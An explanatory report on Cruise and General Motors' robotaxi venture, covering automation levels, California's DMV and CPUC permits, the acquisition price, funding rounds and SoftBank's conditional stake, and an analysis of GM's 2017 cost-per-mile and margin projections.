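# Cruise and General Motors' plan for robotaxi fleets

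## What is a robotaxi, and what permissions does a fleet need?

Kyle Vogt and Dan Kan founded Cruise, a developer of self-driving cars, in San Francisco in October 2013. They first planned to sell a $10,000 kit that would steer an Audi along the highway, but the company never released it. By 2015 its engineers were writing software for cars that could drive themselves through a city. General Motors (GM), the Detroit carmaker, bought Cruise in March 2016. In November 2017, GM executives told investors that they would launch large fleets of driverless taxis in 2019, but they did not do so that year. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and lost its permit in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. GM stopped funding Cruise in December 2024, having spent more than $10 billion.

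GM had promised a robotaxi service, in which paying passengers would use an app to hail cars with no human driver. For the passenger, it works much like Uber. Engineers and regulators describe driving automation with a scale from SAE International, a standards body, that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road throughout. Super Cruise, GM's hands-off feature for private cars, works this way. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles. They also drive themselves only under set conditions, but nobody has to be ready to take over, because the system brings the car to a safe stop if it cannot go on. Level 5 would remove the conditions, and no robotaxi company operates at that level.

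### One trip across San Francisco

A robotaxi can take a trip only if the trip falls within the car's operating domain, meaning the places, hours, speeds and weather in which the system is meant to work. In early 2022, Cruise could run paid rides with a safety driver on some San Francisco roads between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2022). Cruise could therefore accept a paid trip on those roads at 11 p.m. but not at 5 p.m.

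Domains vary widely. One entry in *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, a list kept by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), covers parts or all of 26 cities in and around Los Angeles, at all hours and speeds and in all rain and fog. A company that "launches in a city" may therefore operate on a few quiet streets at night or across most of a metropolis, and investors can learn little from an announcement that leaves out the domain.

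A robotaxi may arrive with a safety driver in the driver's seat. This person works for the company, watches the road and can take over at once. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's testing regulations, uses the term "test driver" for the same person. The car is driverless only when the driver's seat is empty and there is no safety driver elsewhere in the car.

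Suppose that partway through a trip, a removal van blocks the lane and a worker is waving traffic through on the wrong side of the road. If the software cannot work out how to proceed, the car stops and sends a request for remote assistance. A staff member in an office looks at the camera feeds and guides the car, for instance by confirming that it may pass the van or by giving it another route, but the software still steers. California distinguishes this job from that of a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time from a distance. Driverless cars therefore still need staff, and the number of cars one person can look after directly affects the cost of a ride.

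On a test run of the same trip, a safety driver is aboard. As the car edges out around the van, the safety driver thinks the gap is too small and takes the wheel. This is a disengagement, a moment in testing when the system switches off or a human takes over. California began requiring companies to report disengagements in 2014, and in 2017 the annual reports were among the few public sources of data on how well any company's cars could drive.

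Disengagement counts are a poor way to compare companies. A firm can lower its count by testing on easy streets or by telling its safety drivers to intervene less. The California DMV describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The reports also leave out simulation, private roads and testing in other states, and a company did not have to report disengagements in its commercial service. In 2026 the DMV replaced disengagements with other measures, including system failures, hard braking, and cases in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane until somebody drives it away or retrieves it.

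### How the car drives itself

California's regulations break driving down into steering, controlling speed, detecting and classifying what is on the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, and they exclude choosing the destination. A robotaxi's computers have to perform these tasks continuously. Most companies, including Cruise, built their systems in broadly similar ways.

A robotaxi first needs sensors to detect what is around it. Cameras provide colour and fine detail, which the software needs to tell a red light from a green one, but they are weak at measuring distance and work less well in glare and darkness. Radar sends out radio waves to measure how far away an object is and how fast it is moving. It works well in fog and rain, but its picture is coarse. Lidar uses laser pulses to build a detailed three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. The Cruise AV, the converted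 Chevrolet Bolt that Cruise ran in San Francisco, carried all three so that one sensor could compensate for another's weakness.

The software compares what the sensors pick up with a map the company has already made of lanes, kerbs, stop lines and traffic lights. This fixes the car's position far more precisely than satellite navigation alone. Robotaxi services spread district by district partly because companies have to map each new area, keep the map current, and test their cars there.

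The software then predicts how other road users will move over the next few seconds. For example, it estimates how likely a cyclist ahead is to carry on straight or swing out around a parked car. It does this for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian at once. Prediction is arguably the hardest part of city driving, because what other people do depends partly on what the car does. A planning program then picks a path and speed that avoid the likely movements of others and obey the traffic rules, and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The cycle repeats many times a second.

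Sometimes the car cannot continue, for example because a sensor fails or thick fog takes it outside its domain. In a Level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat would take over. A Level 4 car must carry out its own fallback, so it needs enough backup equipment to do this after something has broken. The fallback should bring the car to what the California regulations call a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the chance of a crash. The definition doesn't specify where to stop. Pulling over to the kerb is usually better than blocking a lane, but after a collision it can be more dangerous to move than to stay still, as it was in Cruise's crash of October 2023.

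### The Californian permits, in order

A robotaxi operator needs approval from two state agencies before it can charge fares in San Francisco. The DMV decides whether the car may drive itself on public roads, under a 2012 law. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the operator may carry passengers. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (September 2026), a proposed ruling, sets out the legal basis for this split. It classifies a robotaxi operator as a charter-party carrier, like a limousine firm, which applies to the CPUC once it has its DMV permit.

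The DMV's own process has three stages.

1. **Testing with a safety driver.** The company must already have tried its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the intended domain. It must train its safety drivers, identify them to the DMV, and show that it can pay $5 million in damages. The application fee is $3,600 for up to ten cars and twenty drivers.
2. **Testing without a driver.** Under the current rules the company must first cover 50,000 miles in self-driving mode with a safety driver, on public roads throughout the domain. It also needs trained remote staff.
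3. **Deployment**, which means operation outside a testing programme. For a driverless car, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles, this time driverless, and a certificate that the car cannot drive itself outside its domain. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

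The state introduced the mileage thresholds in regulations adopted on 28 April 2026, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Cruise went through the same three steps under lighter rules. The thresholds are still low. American drivers are involved in roughly one death for every 80 million miles, so 50,000 miles without a fatal crash is almost no evidence of how often one would occur. Most of the evidence that a fleet is safe therefore has to come from the safety case.

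A permit to test with a safety driver was easier to get than one to test without. In December 2019, 65 companies could test autonomous vehicles in California, but only Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo could do so with nobody aboard, according to Streetsblog California's *DMV to Allow Testing of Autonomous Light-Duty Trucks on CA Roads* (2019). The count doesn't show how many of the others had applied to do the same. Still, having a permit to test with a safety driver was weak evidence that a company was close to running a taxi service.

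The Commission's permits sit on top of the DMV's. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes two pilot programmes, which date from May 2018 and forbid fares, and two deployment programmes, which date from November 2020 and allow them. They pair up with the DMV's permits as follows:

| What the company wants to do | DMV permit | Commission permit |
|---|---|---|
| Test with a safety driver, no passengers | Testing with a driver | None |
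| Test driverless, no passengers | Driverless testing | None |
| Carry the public free, with a safety driver | Testing with a driver | Drivered pilot |
| Carry the public free, driverless | Driverless testing | Driverless pilot |
| Charge fares, with a safety driver | Deployment | Drivered deployment |
| Charge fares, driverless | Deployment | Driverless deployment |

When GM's executives spoke to investors in November 2017, the Commission had no programme for robotaxi passengers. Throughout 2019, the year GM intended to launch, no Commission programme allowed fares. The Commission issued the first permits to charge fares in February 2022, to Cruise and Waymo, and those still required a safety driver (CPUC, 2022).

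For driverless rides, the Commission also requires a passenger safety plan describing how the company will protect people riding alone. The commissioners vote on applications to charge for these rides. Later changes can also take months. On 28 January 2026, Waymo asked to extend its driverless service to more of Northern and Southern California and to use a new vehicle. Both changes also needed the DMV's approval. The Commission approved the updated safety plan in August, over protests from San Diego's transit system and its taxi advisory committee (CPUC, 2026). Local bodies can object in this way, but they have no veto.

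Some of the Commission's rules fit robotaxis awkwardly because they were written with limousines in mind. A 19-point vehicle inspection covers windscreen wipers, the rear-view mirror and the adjustment of the front seat. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had to request an exemption because its purpose-built vehicle has none of these. The law firm Covington & Burling points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the DMV's overhaul of April 2026 left the Commission's requirements unchanged.

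The DMV can also suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise's in October 2023. Under the 2026 rules, it can instead limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather the vehicles drive.

### Washington, Arizona and Texas

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles, and the states regulate drivers and the use of the roads. A driverless car doesn't fit neatly into that division because the vehicle is also the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, sets the safety standards that every new car must meet, but it does not license robotaxi services. Manufacturers certify their own cars as compliant, and a car built without a steering wheel or pedals may need a federal exemption. NHTSA can also force a recall when it finds a safety defect. If the defect is in the software, the recall can be a wireless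 update that doesn't require bringing the cars in.

Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. An applicant for a deployment permit in California must give the DMV copies of the previous year's crash reports to NHTSA.

Other states required much less. In March 2018, Arizona's governor ordered companies that wanted to run cars with nobody aboard to confirm to the state in writing that the cars met federal standards, could obey traffic law and would reach a minimal risk condition if the system failed. A company needed the same kind of permit as Uber to carry paying passengers. Waymo received one in February 2018, more than two and a half years before California's Commission created any programme that allowed companies to charge fares.

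Texas went further with a 2017 law that allowed driverless cars on the road without any special permit, provided that they were insured and registered, carried a data recorder and could obey traffic law. The law also barred cities from adding their own rules. The legislature did not pass a law requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles until 2025, so before then the timing of a launch in Phoenix or Austin depended mainly on when the company judged its cars ready. In San Francisco, where Cruise did most of its work, the company also had to persuade two agencies.

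### Timeline, 2013 to 2026

- **October 2013:** Kyle Vogt and Dan Kan found Cruise in San Francisco.
- **March 2016:** GM buys the company.
- **November 2017:** GM tells investors that it will launch large robotaxi fleets in 2019.
- **May 2018:** California's Public Utilities Commission allows free rides for the public in test cars.
- **December 2019:** The target year ends without a launch.
- **November 2020:** The Commission creates programmes under which robotaxis may charge fares.
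- **June 2022:** Cruise receives California's first permit to charge for driverless rides.
- **October 2023:** A Cruise car drags a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the DMV suspends the company's driverless permits.
- **December 2024:** GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis.
- **August 2026:** Waymo wins approval to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026).

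## Why did General Motors buy Cruise, and who paid for it?

When General Motors announced the purchase in March 2016, Cruise was less than two and a half years old, had about 40 employees and had never released a product. GM spent $8.1 billion on research and development that year and was about to launch its own hands-off driving system for highways. It wanted Cruise for software that could drive in a city, and for the people writing it.

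### From a highway kit to city streets

Before he worked on cars, Vogt helped found the online video companies Justin.tv, Socialcam and Twitch, New Atlas reported when Cruise introduced its first product. Kan's brother Justin also helped found Justin.tv.

That first product was the RP-1, the $10,000 highway kit, for which Cruise began taking orders in June 2014. The company's fact sheet, published by Autoblog (2014), lists about eight employees, mostly engineers from MIT, and a first run of 50 kits. Cruise would install the kits in 2012 or later Audi A4s and S4s at its San Francisco workshop. A pod of sensors sat on the roof, and a small computer in the boot controlled the steering, accelerator and brakes. Buyers had to live in California and might get the kit as early as 2015, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *With A $10,000 Kit Your Car Could (Kind of) Drive Itself*.

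The RP-1 kit kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, but a human driver had to stay ready to take over. This is closest to Level 2 on the SAE scale, though Cruise advertised the kit with the line "Join the driverless revolution". Vogt promoted it by saying that drivers could take their hands off the wheel, which he told IEEE Spectrum they could not do in a Mercedes S-Class costing well over $90,000.

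The whole first run of RP-1 kits would have brought in $500,000. A business that sold kits for two Audi models in one state had little room to grow, which may help explain why Cruise dropped it and turned to city driving. City driving was a much harder problem, because a system that keeps a car in its lane and a safe distance from the car ahead on the highway doesn't have to work out whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. Cruise's early work on the RP-1 is therefore weak evidence of how close the company was to a robotaxi when GM approached it.

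### What GM wanted

GM first discussed taking a stake in Cruise, which was planning a new round of venture capital. The talks turned into a purchase, and the two sides settled the whole agreement in less than six weeks, according to *GM Buying Self-Driving Tech Startup for More Than $1 Billion* (Primack and Korosec, 2016). Until then Cruise had raised a little over $18 million from investors including Spark Capital and Y Combinator, most recently at a valuation of about $90 million.

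General Motors said in *GM to Acquire Cruise Automation to Accelerate Autonomous Vehicle Development* (2016) that it was buying Cruise to speed up its work on self-driving cars by adding the startup's "deep software talent and rapid development capability." Mark Reuss, GM's head of product development, called Cruise's technology an advantage unmatched in the industry and said GM would invest significantly in the team. Cruise's highway kit is unlikely to have been the attraction, because GM planned to introduce its own highway system, Super Cruise, on a Cadillac in 2017. Critics had also accused GM of letting Google and other technology companies take the lead in self-driving cars.

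The purchase was one of several bets that GM made in 2016 on people who would ride in cars without owning them. General Motors' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for that year, lists the others:

- In January GM paid $500 million for 9% of Lyft, the ride-hailing company.
- In the same month it launched Maven, a car-sharing brand that reached 16 American cities by the end of the year.
- In March it began renting cars by the week to Lyft drivers, and in November it announced a similar trial with Uber.

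Lyft had the passengers and the app, GM had the factories, and Cruise was to supply the self-driving technology. The annual report describes a plan for "an integrated network of on-demand autonomous vehicles" in the United States. By then GM was testing cars in San Francisco; Scottsdale, Arizona; and Warren, Michigan.

GM gave no launch date when it announced the purchase of Cruise. In its annual report, published in early 2017, it said only that it believed more advanced features would "eventually lead to fully autonomous vehicles". GM set the 2019 launch target later that year.

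### $581 million or $1 billion?

Sources give two prices for Cruise, and both are defensible. Primack and Korosec reported in March 2016 that the deal was worth more than $1 billion. GM's annual report says the company paid $581 million when the deal closed on 12 May 2016, with $291 million in cash and about $290 million in new GM shares, valued at that day's closing price.

The difference is what GM agreed to pay later. GM's finance chief, Chuck Stevens, said on a July 2016 earnings call that the company had made further agreements to retain key employees and reward them for reaching technological and commercial milestones. Primack (2016), in *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation*, went back to the original sources, who stood by $1 billion after one of them checked the deal documents. A GM spokesman declined to give figures but confirmed that GM was treating anything above $581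 million as an employment cost.

If the sellers of a company must stay in their jobs to receive a payment, the buyer generally has to record it as pay for future work. The $581 million is what GM paid for the company, while the $1 billion also includes what it might pay to keep the team and reward its success. The difference implies deferred awards and other items of at least about $420 million, though GM did not publish the breakdown. The milestone awards also gave key people at Cruise a stake in reaching commercial service. Without knowing the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether the awards influenced the dates that Cruise and GM later gave.

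GM's accountants then divided the $581 million among the things GM had bought. They assigned $130 million to intangible assets, mainly research still in progress, and subtracted $39 million for deferred taxes and other items. The remaining $490 million was goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any identifiable asset. Under accounting rules, a buyer can't list a skilled workforce as an asset, so goodwill also included the value of Cruise's engineers. GM attributed most of the goodwill to the benefits it expected from combining the two businesses.

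GM paid $581 million for Cruise, more than six times Cruise's last valuation and about $14.5 million per employee. Goodwill made up 84% of the price, and GM classed even the technology as unfinished. The price was roughly 7% of what GM spent on research and development in a year, so GM could afford to be wrong about Cruise in 2016. The purchase alone is therefore weak evidence that its managers thought robotaxis were close.

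### Independent, with GM in control

GM promised that Cruise would operate as "an independent unit" and stay in San Francisco, but placed it within GM's new autonomous vehicle team, led by GM vice president Doug Parks. For its first two years under GM, Cruise had no outside shareholders.

That changed in May 2018, when GM created a separate company, GM Cruise Holdings, and sold part of it to the Vision Fund, a very large technology fund set up by the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank. GM put its Cruise business into the new company along with Strobe, a lidar developer it owned. According to General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2018) of 31 May, a notice to the US securities regulator, GM appointed five directors. SoftBank could nominate one more, subject to regulatory approval, and could veto certain decisions, such as issuing shares that ranked above its own. Honda, which invested that October, could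 send an observer to board meetings but had no director.

Outside shareholders gave Cruise some distance from GM. Cruise had its own valuation and could pay engineers in Cruise shares, as a start-up would. Those awards paid out only after an event such as a stock market flotation, so staff had a reason to want one. Dan Ammann, a former GM president who was running Cruise by May 2019, reportedly favoured a flotation. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, wanted Cruise to help with automated features for GM's private cars, according to *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO* (Hetzner, 2022). Ammann was forced out in December 2021, and Vogt took over. Cruise ran its daily work independently, but GM prevailed when it disagreed with Cruise's chief executive about strategy.

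### The outside money

Cruise's valuation rose with every round for which the company or GM announced one:

| Date | Investors | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | SoftBank | $900 million at closing, $1.35 billion later on a condition | $11.5 billion |
| May 2018 | GM | $1.1 billion | Same deal |
| October 2018 | Honda | $750 million for 5.7%, plus about $2 billion over 12 years | $14.6 billion |
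| May 2019 | T. Rowe Price funds, GM, SoftBank, Honda | $1.15 billion | $19 billion |
| January 2021 | Microsoft, GM, Honda, institutions | More than $2 billion | $30 billion |
| April 2021 | Walmart and others, extending the January round | Round grows to $2.75 billion | Not stated |

Much of this money was conditional, slow to arrive or GM's own. When Cruise (2019) announced its May round, it said it had secured commitments of $7.25 billion within a year, which matches the total of the first four rows of the table. That total includes GM's $1.1 billion, a conditional $1.35 billion from SoftBank that was not yet due, and Honda's 12-year commitment of $2 billion, most of which was an annual fee, according to General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2018) of 3 October. Without these SoftBank and Honda amounts, the total falls to $3.9 billion.

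Outside investors bought at most $5.55 billion of new Cruise shares across all the rounds. The true figure is lower because that total includes GM's own purchases in the 2019 and 2021 rounds. Boyle (2021) reported in *Walmart invests in autonomous-car startup Cruise* that Walmart did not disclose the size of its stake.

Cruise's $19 billion valuation explicitly included $1.35 billion that SoftBank had not yet paid. SoftBank's shares also carried a 7% annual dividend and a right to get its money back first if Cruise were sold or wound up. These protections made them worth more than ordinary shares, so applying their price to every share overstates Cruise's value.

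The valuations also did not follow progress towards a launch. The May 2019 announcement contained no update on deployment, according to Agence France-Presse's *GM Autonomous Unit Cruise Valued at $19 Billion in Funding Round* (2019), although GM still planned to start a taxi service that year. No service launched that year, yet in January 2021 investors agreed to a valuation more than 50% higher. They were valuing Cruise on the size of a possible future market at least as much as on when that market would arrive.

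### SoftBank's condition

SoftBank's deal is better evidence on timing, because a large payment depended on whether the cars were ready. The fund paid $900 million at closing and owed another $1.35 billion only when Cruise was ready for commercial deployment. In GM Cruise Holdings' *Form of Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2018), this means the date on which the company is ready to "commercially deploy vehicles in fully driverless operation". The process had four steps:

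1. If Cruise expected to be ready within 120 days, it could tell SoftBank in advance. This forecast was not binding, and missing it did not breach the agreement.
2. Once it was ready, Cruise had three business days to send a formal notice.
3. SoftBank then had up to 50 days to pay, or longer if competition approvals took more time.
4. If SoftBank failed to pay when it had to, it would lose its vetoes for as long as the money was overdue, and its dividend would stop building up. After another 15 days, its dividend rate would halve permanently and its shares would convert into fewer ordinary ones.

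SoftBank paid $1,000 a share in its first payment, in 2018, and agreed to pay $1,515.15 a share in its second, once the cars were ready. The negotiators had, in effect, agreed that readiness would make each share worth about 50% more. The first payment bought 10.9% of the company, which implies a value of about $8.3 billion. GM announced a valuation of $11.5 billion, which assumed that SoftBank had made both payments, including the second at the higher price.

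The two companies' investments would provide the capital to reach "commercialization at scale beginning in 2019", according to General Motors' *SoftBank Vision Fund to Invest $2.25 Billion in GM Cruise* (2018). But the clause on SoftBank's second payment contains no deadline, so SoftBank would make that payment whenever Cruise was ready, in 2019 or later, and would never make it if Cruise was never ready.

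Neither side could seek to cash out for seven years, until 2025. On the day of the announcement, Michael Ronen, who managed the investment for SoftBank, called this a good benchmark for how long the technology needed to get "at least, close to maturity" (Korosec, 2018, *SoftBank Will Invest $2.25 Billion in GM's Self-Driving Car Unit Cruise*). The terms left GM to bear most of the cost of a delay. They don't prove that SoftBank disbelieved GM's date, because investors often pay in stages and the technology could launch in 2019 and mature in 2025.

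One weakness of the test was that it required no minimum fleet, particular city, paying passengers or outside judge. Cruise, which GM controlled, would decide when to send the notice.

### Ready in 2022

Cruise declared the condition met on 1 February 2022, more than two years after the end of the target year. Robotics 24/7's *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Vogt as writing that SoftBank had agreed to pay "when we started operating fully driverless cars". On the same day, Cruise opened a public waiting list for free driverless rides in San Francisco. It could not yet charge for them. *Cruise to raise $1.35 billion from SoftBank as it readies robotaxis* (Lee and Jin, 2022) reports that Cruise was still hoping for a permit to do so.

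Vogt's wording was looser than the contract's, which referred to readiness for *commercial* deployment. Cruise applied for its first permit to charge fares in September 2021, and the California Public Utilities Commission (2022) did not grant it until 28 February 2022, for trips with a safety driver aboard. In March, Transport Topics' *GM Buys SoftBank's $2.1 Billion Stake in Cruise* still described deployment in a ride-sharing business as something Cruise had yet to achieve. Cruise received its permit to charge for driverless trips in June.

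The contract gives Cruise's reading some support, since it required the company to be ready to deploy but not to have deployed already. But a company without permission to charge for driverless rides is ready for commercial service only in a technical sense. On either reading, the milestone was a small service in part of one city, far short of the large fleets GM had planned for 2019.

### Why GM bought SoftBank out

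SoftBank never made the second payment. On 17 March 2022, GM agreed to buy SoftBank's entire stake for $2.1 billion and to put the $1.35 billion into Cruise in SoftBank's place, which took GM's holding to about 80%, according to General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2022). Only the $1.35 billion went to Cruise, although press reports often added the two sums and described a $3.45 billion investment in the company.

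Hope (2022), in *GM Ups Stake in Cruise*, wrote that the launch of driverless rides had triggered the payment and that SoftBank did not make it. SoftBank may not have been in default, or have refused to pay after inspecting the cars. If Cruise sent its formal notice on 1 February, SoftBank had until 23 March to pay, and the buyout came six days before that deadline.

Neither company explained on the record why SoftBank sold, but SoftBank had an obvious need for cash. Its plan to sell the chip designer Arm to Nvidia had collapsed in February, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said it would be selling "a good chunk of assets". The buyout gave SoftBank $2.1 billion for a stake that had cost it $900 million plus whatever it put into the 2019 round. Still, a fund that expected large robotaxi profits soon would have had a strong reason to stay. Shepardson and Jin (2022) reported that SoftBank's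 exit led industry observers to question whether Cruise would soon earn meaningful revenue and how much more GM would have to spend.

The purchase appealed to GM because it offered control of Cruise. Barra said in General Motors' *GM Announces Additional Investment in Cruise* (2022) that it simplified the list of shareholders and gave both companies "maximum flexibility". It ended SoftBank's vetoes and its seat on the board. It also ended the prospect of Cruise going public, which Vogt called an unnecessary distraction, though he insisted that Cruise would remain an independent company.

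Without a stock market listing, Cruise's employees needed another way to turn their shares into cash, so GM agreed to fund regular offers to buy them. It also removed the condition that had tied their share awards to a listing or sale of the company. The awards covered by the programme were worth about $4 billion, and GM expected to spend between $1 billion and $1.5 billion on it in 2022. In one month, GM had taken on at least $4.45 billion of payments through the programme and the SoftBank deal, more than seven times what it paid for Cruise at closing in 2016.

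Honda, Microsoft and Walmart remained as minority shareholders. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. Its finance chief, Paul Jacobson, said at the time that agreements with some of the largest other shareholders would raise GM's stake in Cruise above 97%. S&P Global reported that GM expected to buy the remaining shares by early 2025.

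## What did General Motors promise investors, and did the figures add up?

General Motors set out its robotaxi plan at an event in San Francisco on 30 November 2017. GM's *General Motors to Host an Investor Event* (2017) invited analysts and institutional investors to a webcast about its "vision for an autonomous future". A month earlier GM had said only that it would deploy driverless cars in "quarters, not years", but at the event its executives gave a year, a cost per mile and a profit margin.

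### A launch in 2019, on two conditions

Dan Ammann, then GM's president, said that "if we continue on our current rate of change" GM would be ready to deploy its technology "in large scale, in the most complex environments, in 2019". Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* also reports that safety would ultimately decide when GM took the driver out of the car. The fleets would start in San Francisco and other cities, according to TTNews' *General Motors Says Self-Driving Taxi Fleets Coming in 2019*. Automotive Fleet's *GM's Cruise Automation Reveals Progress* reported that Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, expected the biggest early opportunities in coastal areas. Press reports of the event name no launch city besides San Francisco and give no number of cars.

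The first condition made the date an extrapolation. Barra (2017), a set of slides from two weeks before the event, shows that GM had built three generations of self-driving car in 15 months. GM assumed that this pace would last, which was risky because engineers tend to meet the common problems of city driving first. The remaining problems are rarer, so they take more miles to find and more work to test. Ammann himself said that a commercial launch was perhaps 10,000 times harder than a demonstration drive around the block.

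The second condition gave GM a good reason to delay if it had to, but the press reports include no crash rate or other standard that the cars had to meet. Without one, investors couldn't measure how close Cruise was. Road testing also wasn't going to show by 2019 whether the cars were safe enough. Vogt said Cruise was on course for up to a million test miles a month in 2018, but even at that rate it would have needed more than six years to cover 80 million miles, the distance in which American drivers are involved in about one death. Cruise would have had to use simulations and less serious crashes to argue that its cars were safe.

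There was some evidence against the date that week. Reporters who rode in Cruise's cars two days before the event found them cautious, and the cars had trouble with double-parked vehicles and traffic cones. Jessica Caldwell, an analyst at the car-research company Edmunds, told TTNews that the ride lacked refinement. Vogt answered that Cruise was solving the hardest problems first, such as safety, and would smooth the ride later. That is a fair answer about comfort but a less convincing one about double-parked vehicles, which are an everyday obstacle in the dense cities GM wanted to serve.

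Ammann also said GM did not see regulation as an obstacle to wide deployment, although California still required a safety driver in every test car.

GM stated the date more bluntly in its next presentation. Barra (2018), the slides for a Deutsche Bank conference in January, lists "commercialization by 2019" with no condition except the usual legal warning about forward-looking statements at the back. GM planned to spend about $1 billion on Cruise and its other autonomous work that year.

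### Car, software and service under one roof

The January slides list four themes for deployment: safety, scalability, complex urban environments and rate of iteration. The slides don't define these terms, but GM's executives had explained most of the ideas in November. The cars had to drive more safely than people do. GM had to be able to build them in large numbers, and it was already making self-driving Bolts in an ordinary assembly plant. Cruise tested in San Francisco because it believed the software would improve faster on difficult streets. The rate of iteration was how quickly GM could use what it learned in the next version of the car.

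GM argued that it had an advantage over its rivals because it would own every part of the business. "We are the only company that has this under one roof", Barra told investors. Her slides of 15 November break the product into 15 parts, including software, sensors, cyber-security, "operations infrastructure" and remote assistance. Elsewhere in the industry, technology companies supplied the software, carmakers built the cars and ride-hailing companies found the passengers. Edelstein (2017), in *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*, noted that GM wanted to do all three.

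According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *GM's Self-Driving Car Strategy*, developing robotaxis in-house would let engineers design the car and its software to fit each other, and let GM keep all the revenue from each ride. GM would also bear all the costs, including those of crashes and idle cars, which companies in a partnership could share.

The ride-hailing service was the weakest part of the case, because GM had the car and the software in-house but not yet the customers. Cruise had a ride-hailing app, but only its employees could use it. GM's Maven brand mostly rented out cars, and Lyft, in which GM owned 9%, had grown closer to Waymo and Ford. Carrier Management (2017) reported that either GM or a partner might run the service. In IndustryWeek's *GM's Self-Driving Cars to Be Ready for Ride-Sharing in 2019*, Morningstar analyst David Whiston said that a partner would probably want a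 share of the earnings, while going alone would mean competing with companies that had served passengers for years.

### The figures GM gave

Chuck Stevens, GM's finance chief, told investors that robotaxis were "potentially bigger than our current core business, with better margins". GM supported this with projections. WardsAuto gives the most detail on those for market share and revenue per car.

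| Measure | In 2017 | GM's projection |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a ride, per mile | About $2.50 | About $1.50 at launch, under $1 by 2025 |
| Ride-hailing's share of US vehicle miles | About 0.1% | 20% at $1 a mile, 75% below $1 |
| Profit margin | About 8% across GM | 20% to 30% |
| Lifetime revenue from one car | About $30,000 | $200,000 or more |
| Price of one long-range lidar sensor | About $20,000 | $300, with no date |

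Ammann put the lifetime revenue of each robotaxi at "several hundred thousands of dollars". GM also expected to earn money by delivering parcels when few people wanted rides, and by selling data from the cars.

### From $2.50 a mile to under $1

GM estimated that Uber and Lyft paid drivers about three quarters of their revenue, and Vogt said that without this cost a ride could fall below $1 a mile. Three quarters of $2.50 a mile is about $1.88, which leaves 62 cents. But drivers also pay for the car, fuel, insurance and cleaning out of their share. A robotaxi company has to pay for these itself, so it saves only the cost of the driver's labour.

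Stevens was more cautious and said that GM had "a path to take 40 percent of the cost out of ride services". A 40% cut from $2.50 leaves $1.50, the figure GM gave for launch. Reaching $1 would require cutting the cost by another third.

*Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026), a transport-planning paper, estimates that a taxi costs $1.39 a mile in wages and $0.82 a mile for the vehicle. Subtracting those wages from GM's $2.50 leaves $1.11, still above the target. The comparison is rough because the wages come from a later year than GM's price, but it also suggests that removing the driver would achieve most of the planned reduction, though not all of it.

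GM expected the rest to come from cheaper cars, longer vehicle lives and higher utilisation, which is the share of time or distance for which a car earns money. Over 200,000 paid miles, saving 50 cents a mile comes to $100,000 per car. Cutting the price of a lidar sensor from $20,000 to $300 would save about 10 cents per paid mile over that distance, so a car with five of them would save almost the full 50 cents.

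Cheaper lidar only reduces GM's launch figure of $1.50 a mile if that figure included the expensive sensors, which is unclear from the press reports. Uber's cars have no lidar, so compared with an ordinary ride at $2.50 a mile, cheaper lidar only limits a cost that automation adds. Batteries mattered much less. In its slides, GM aimed to cut the cost of battery cells from $145 to under $100 per kilowatt-hour, which would save about $2,700 on the Bolt's 60 kilowatt-hour battery, or little more than a cent per paid mile.

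It is also unclear whether the $1 a mile was GM's cost or the passenger's fare, because reports of the event use "cost" for both. If GM spent $1 a mile and kept a margin of 20% to 30%, it would have to charge $1.25 to $1.43, too much to reach the market it expected at $1. If it charged $1 and kept the same margin, it could spend only 70 to 80 cents. GM's projections for margins and demand both hold only in the second case, which is a much harder target than the $1 in the headlines.

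### What one car would have to do

At $1 per paid mile, a car must carry passengers for 200,000 miles to bring in $200,000. It also drives empty to pickups and back to the depot. If half its miles are empty, it must drive 400,000 miles in total to bring in $200,000, or 600,000 miles to bring in $300,000. Few private cars come close to either distance, though an electric car with few moving parts is a sensible choice for such heavy use, as Vogt argued.

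Half is a reasonable guess for the share of a robotaxi's miles driven without passengers. Late in 2025, Waymo's cars spent 44% of their driving time empty, according to state data in *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a study of how to manage electric robotaxi fleets. If the share of miles was similar, a car would need to drive about 357,000 miles to sell 200,000 miles of rides.

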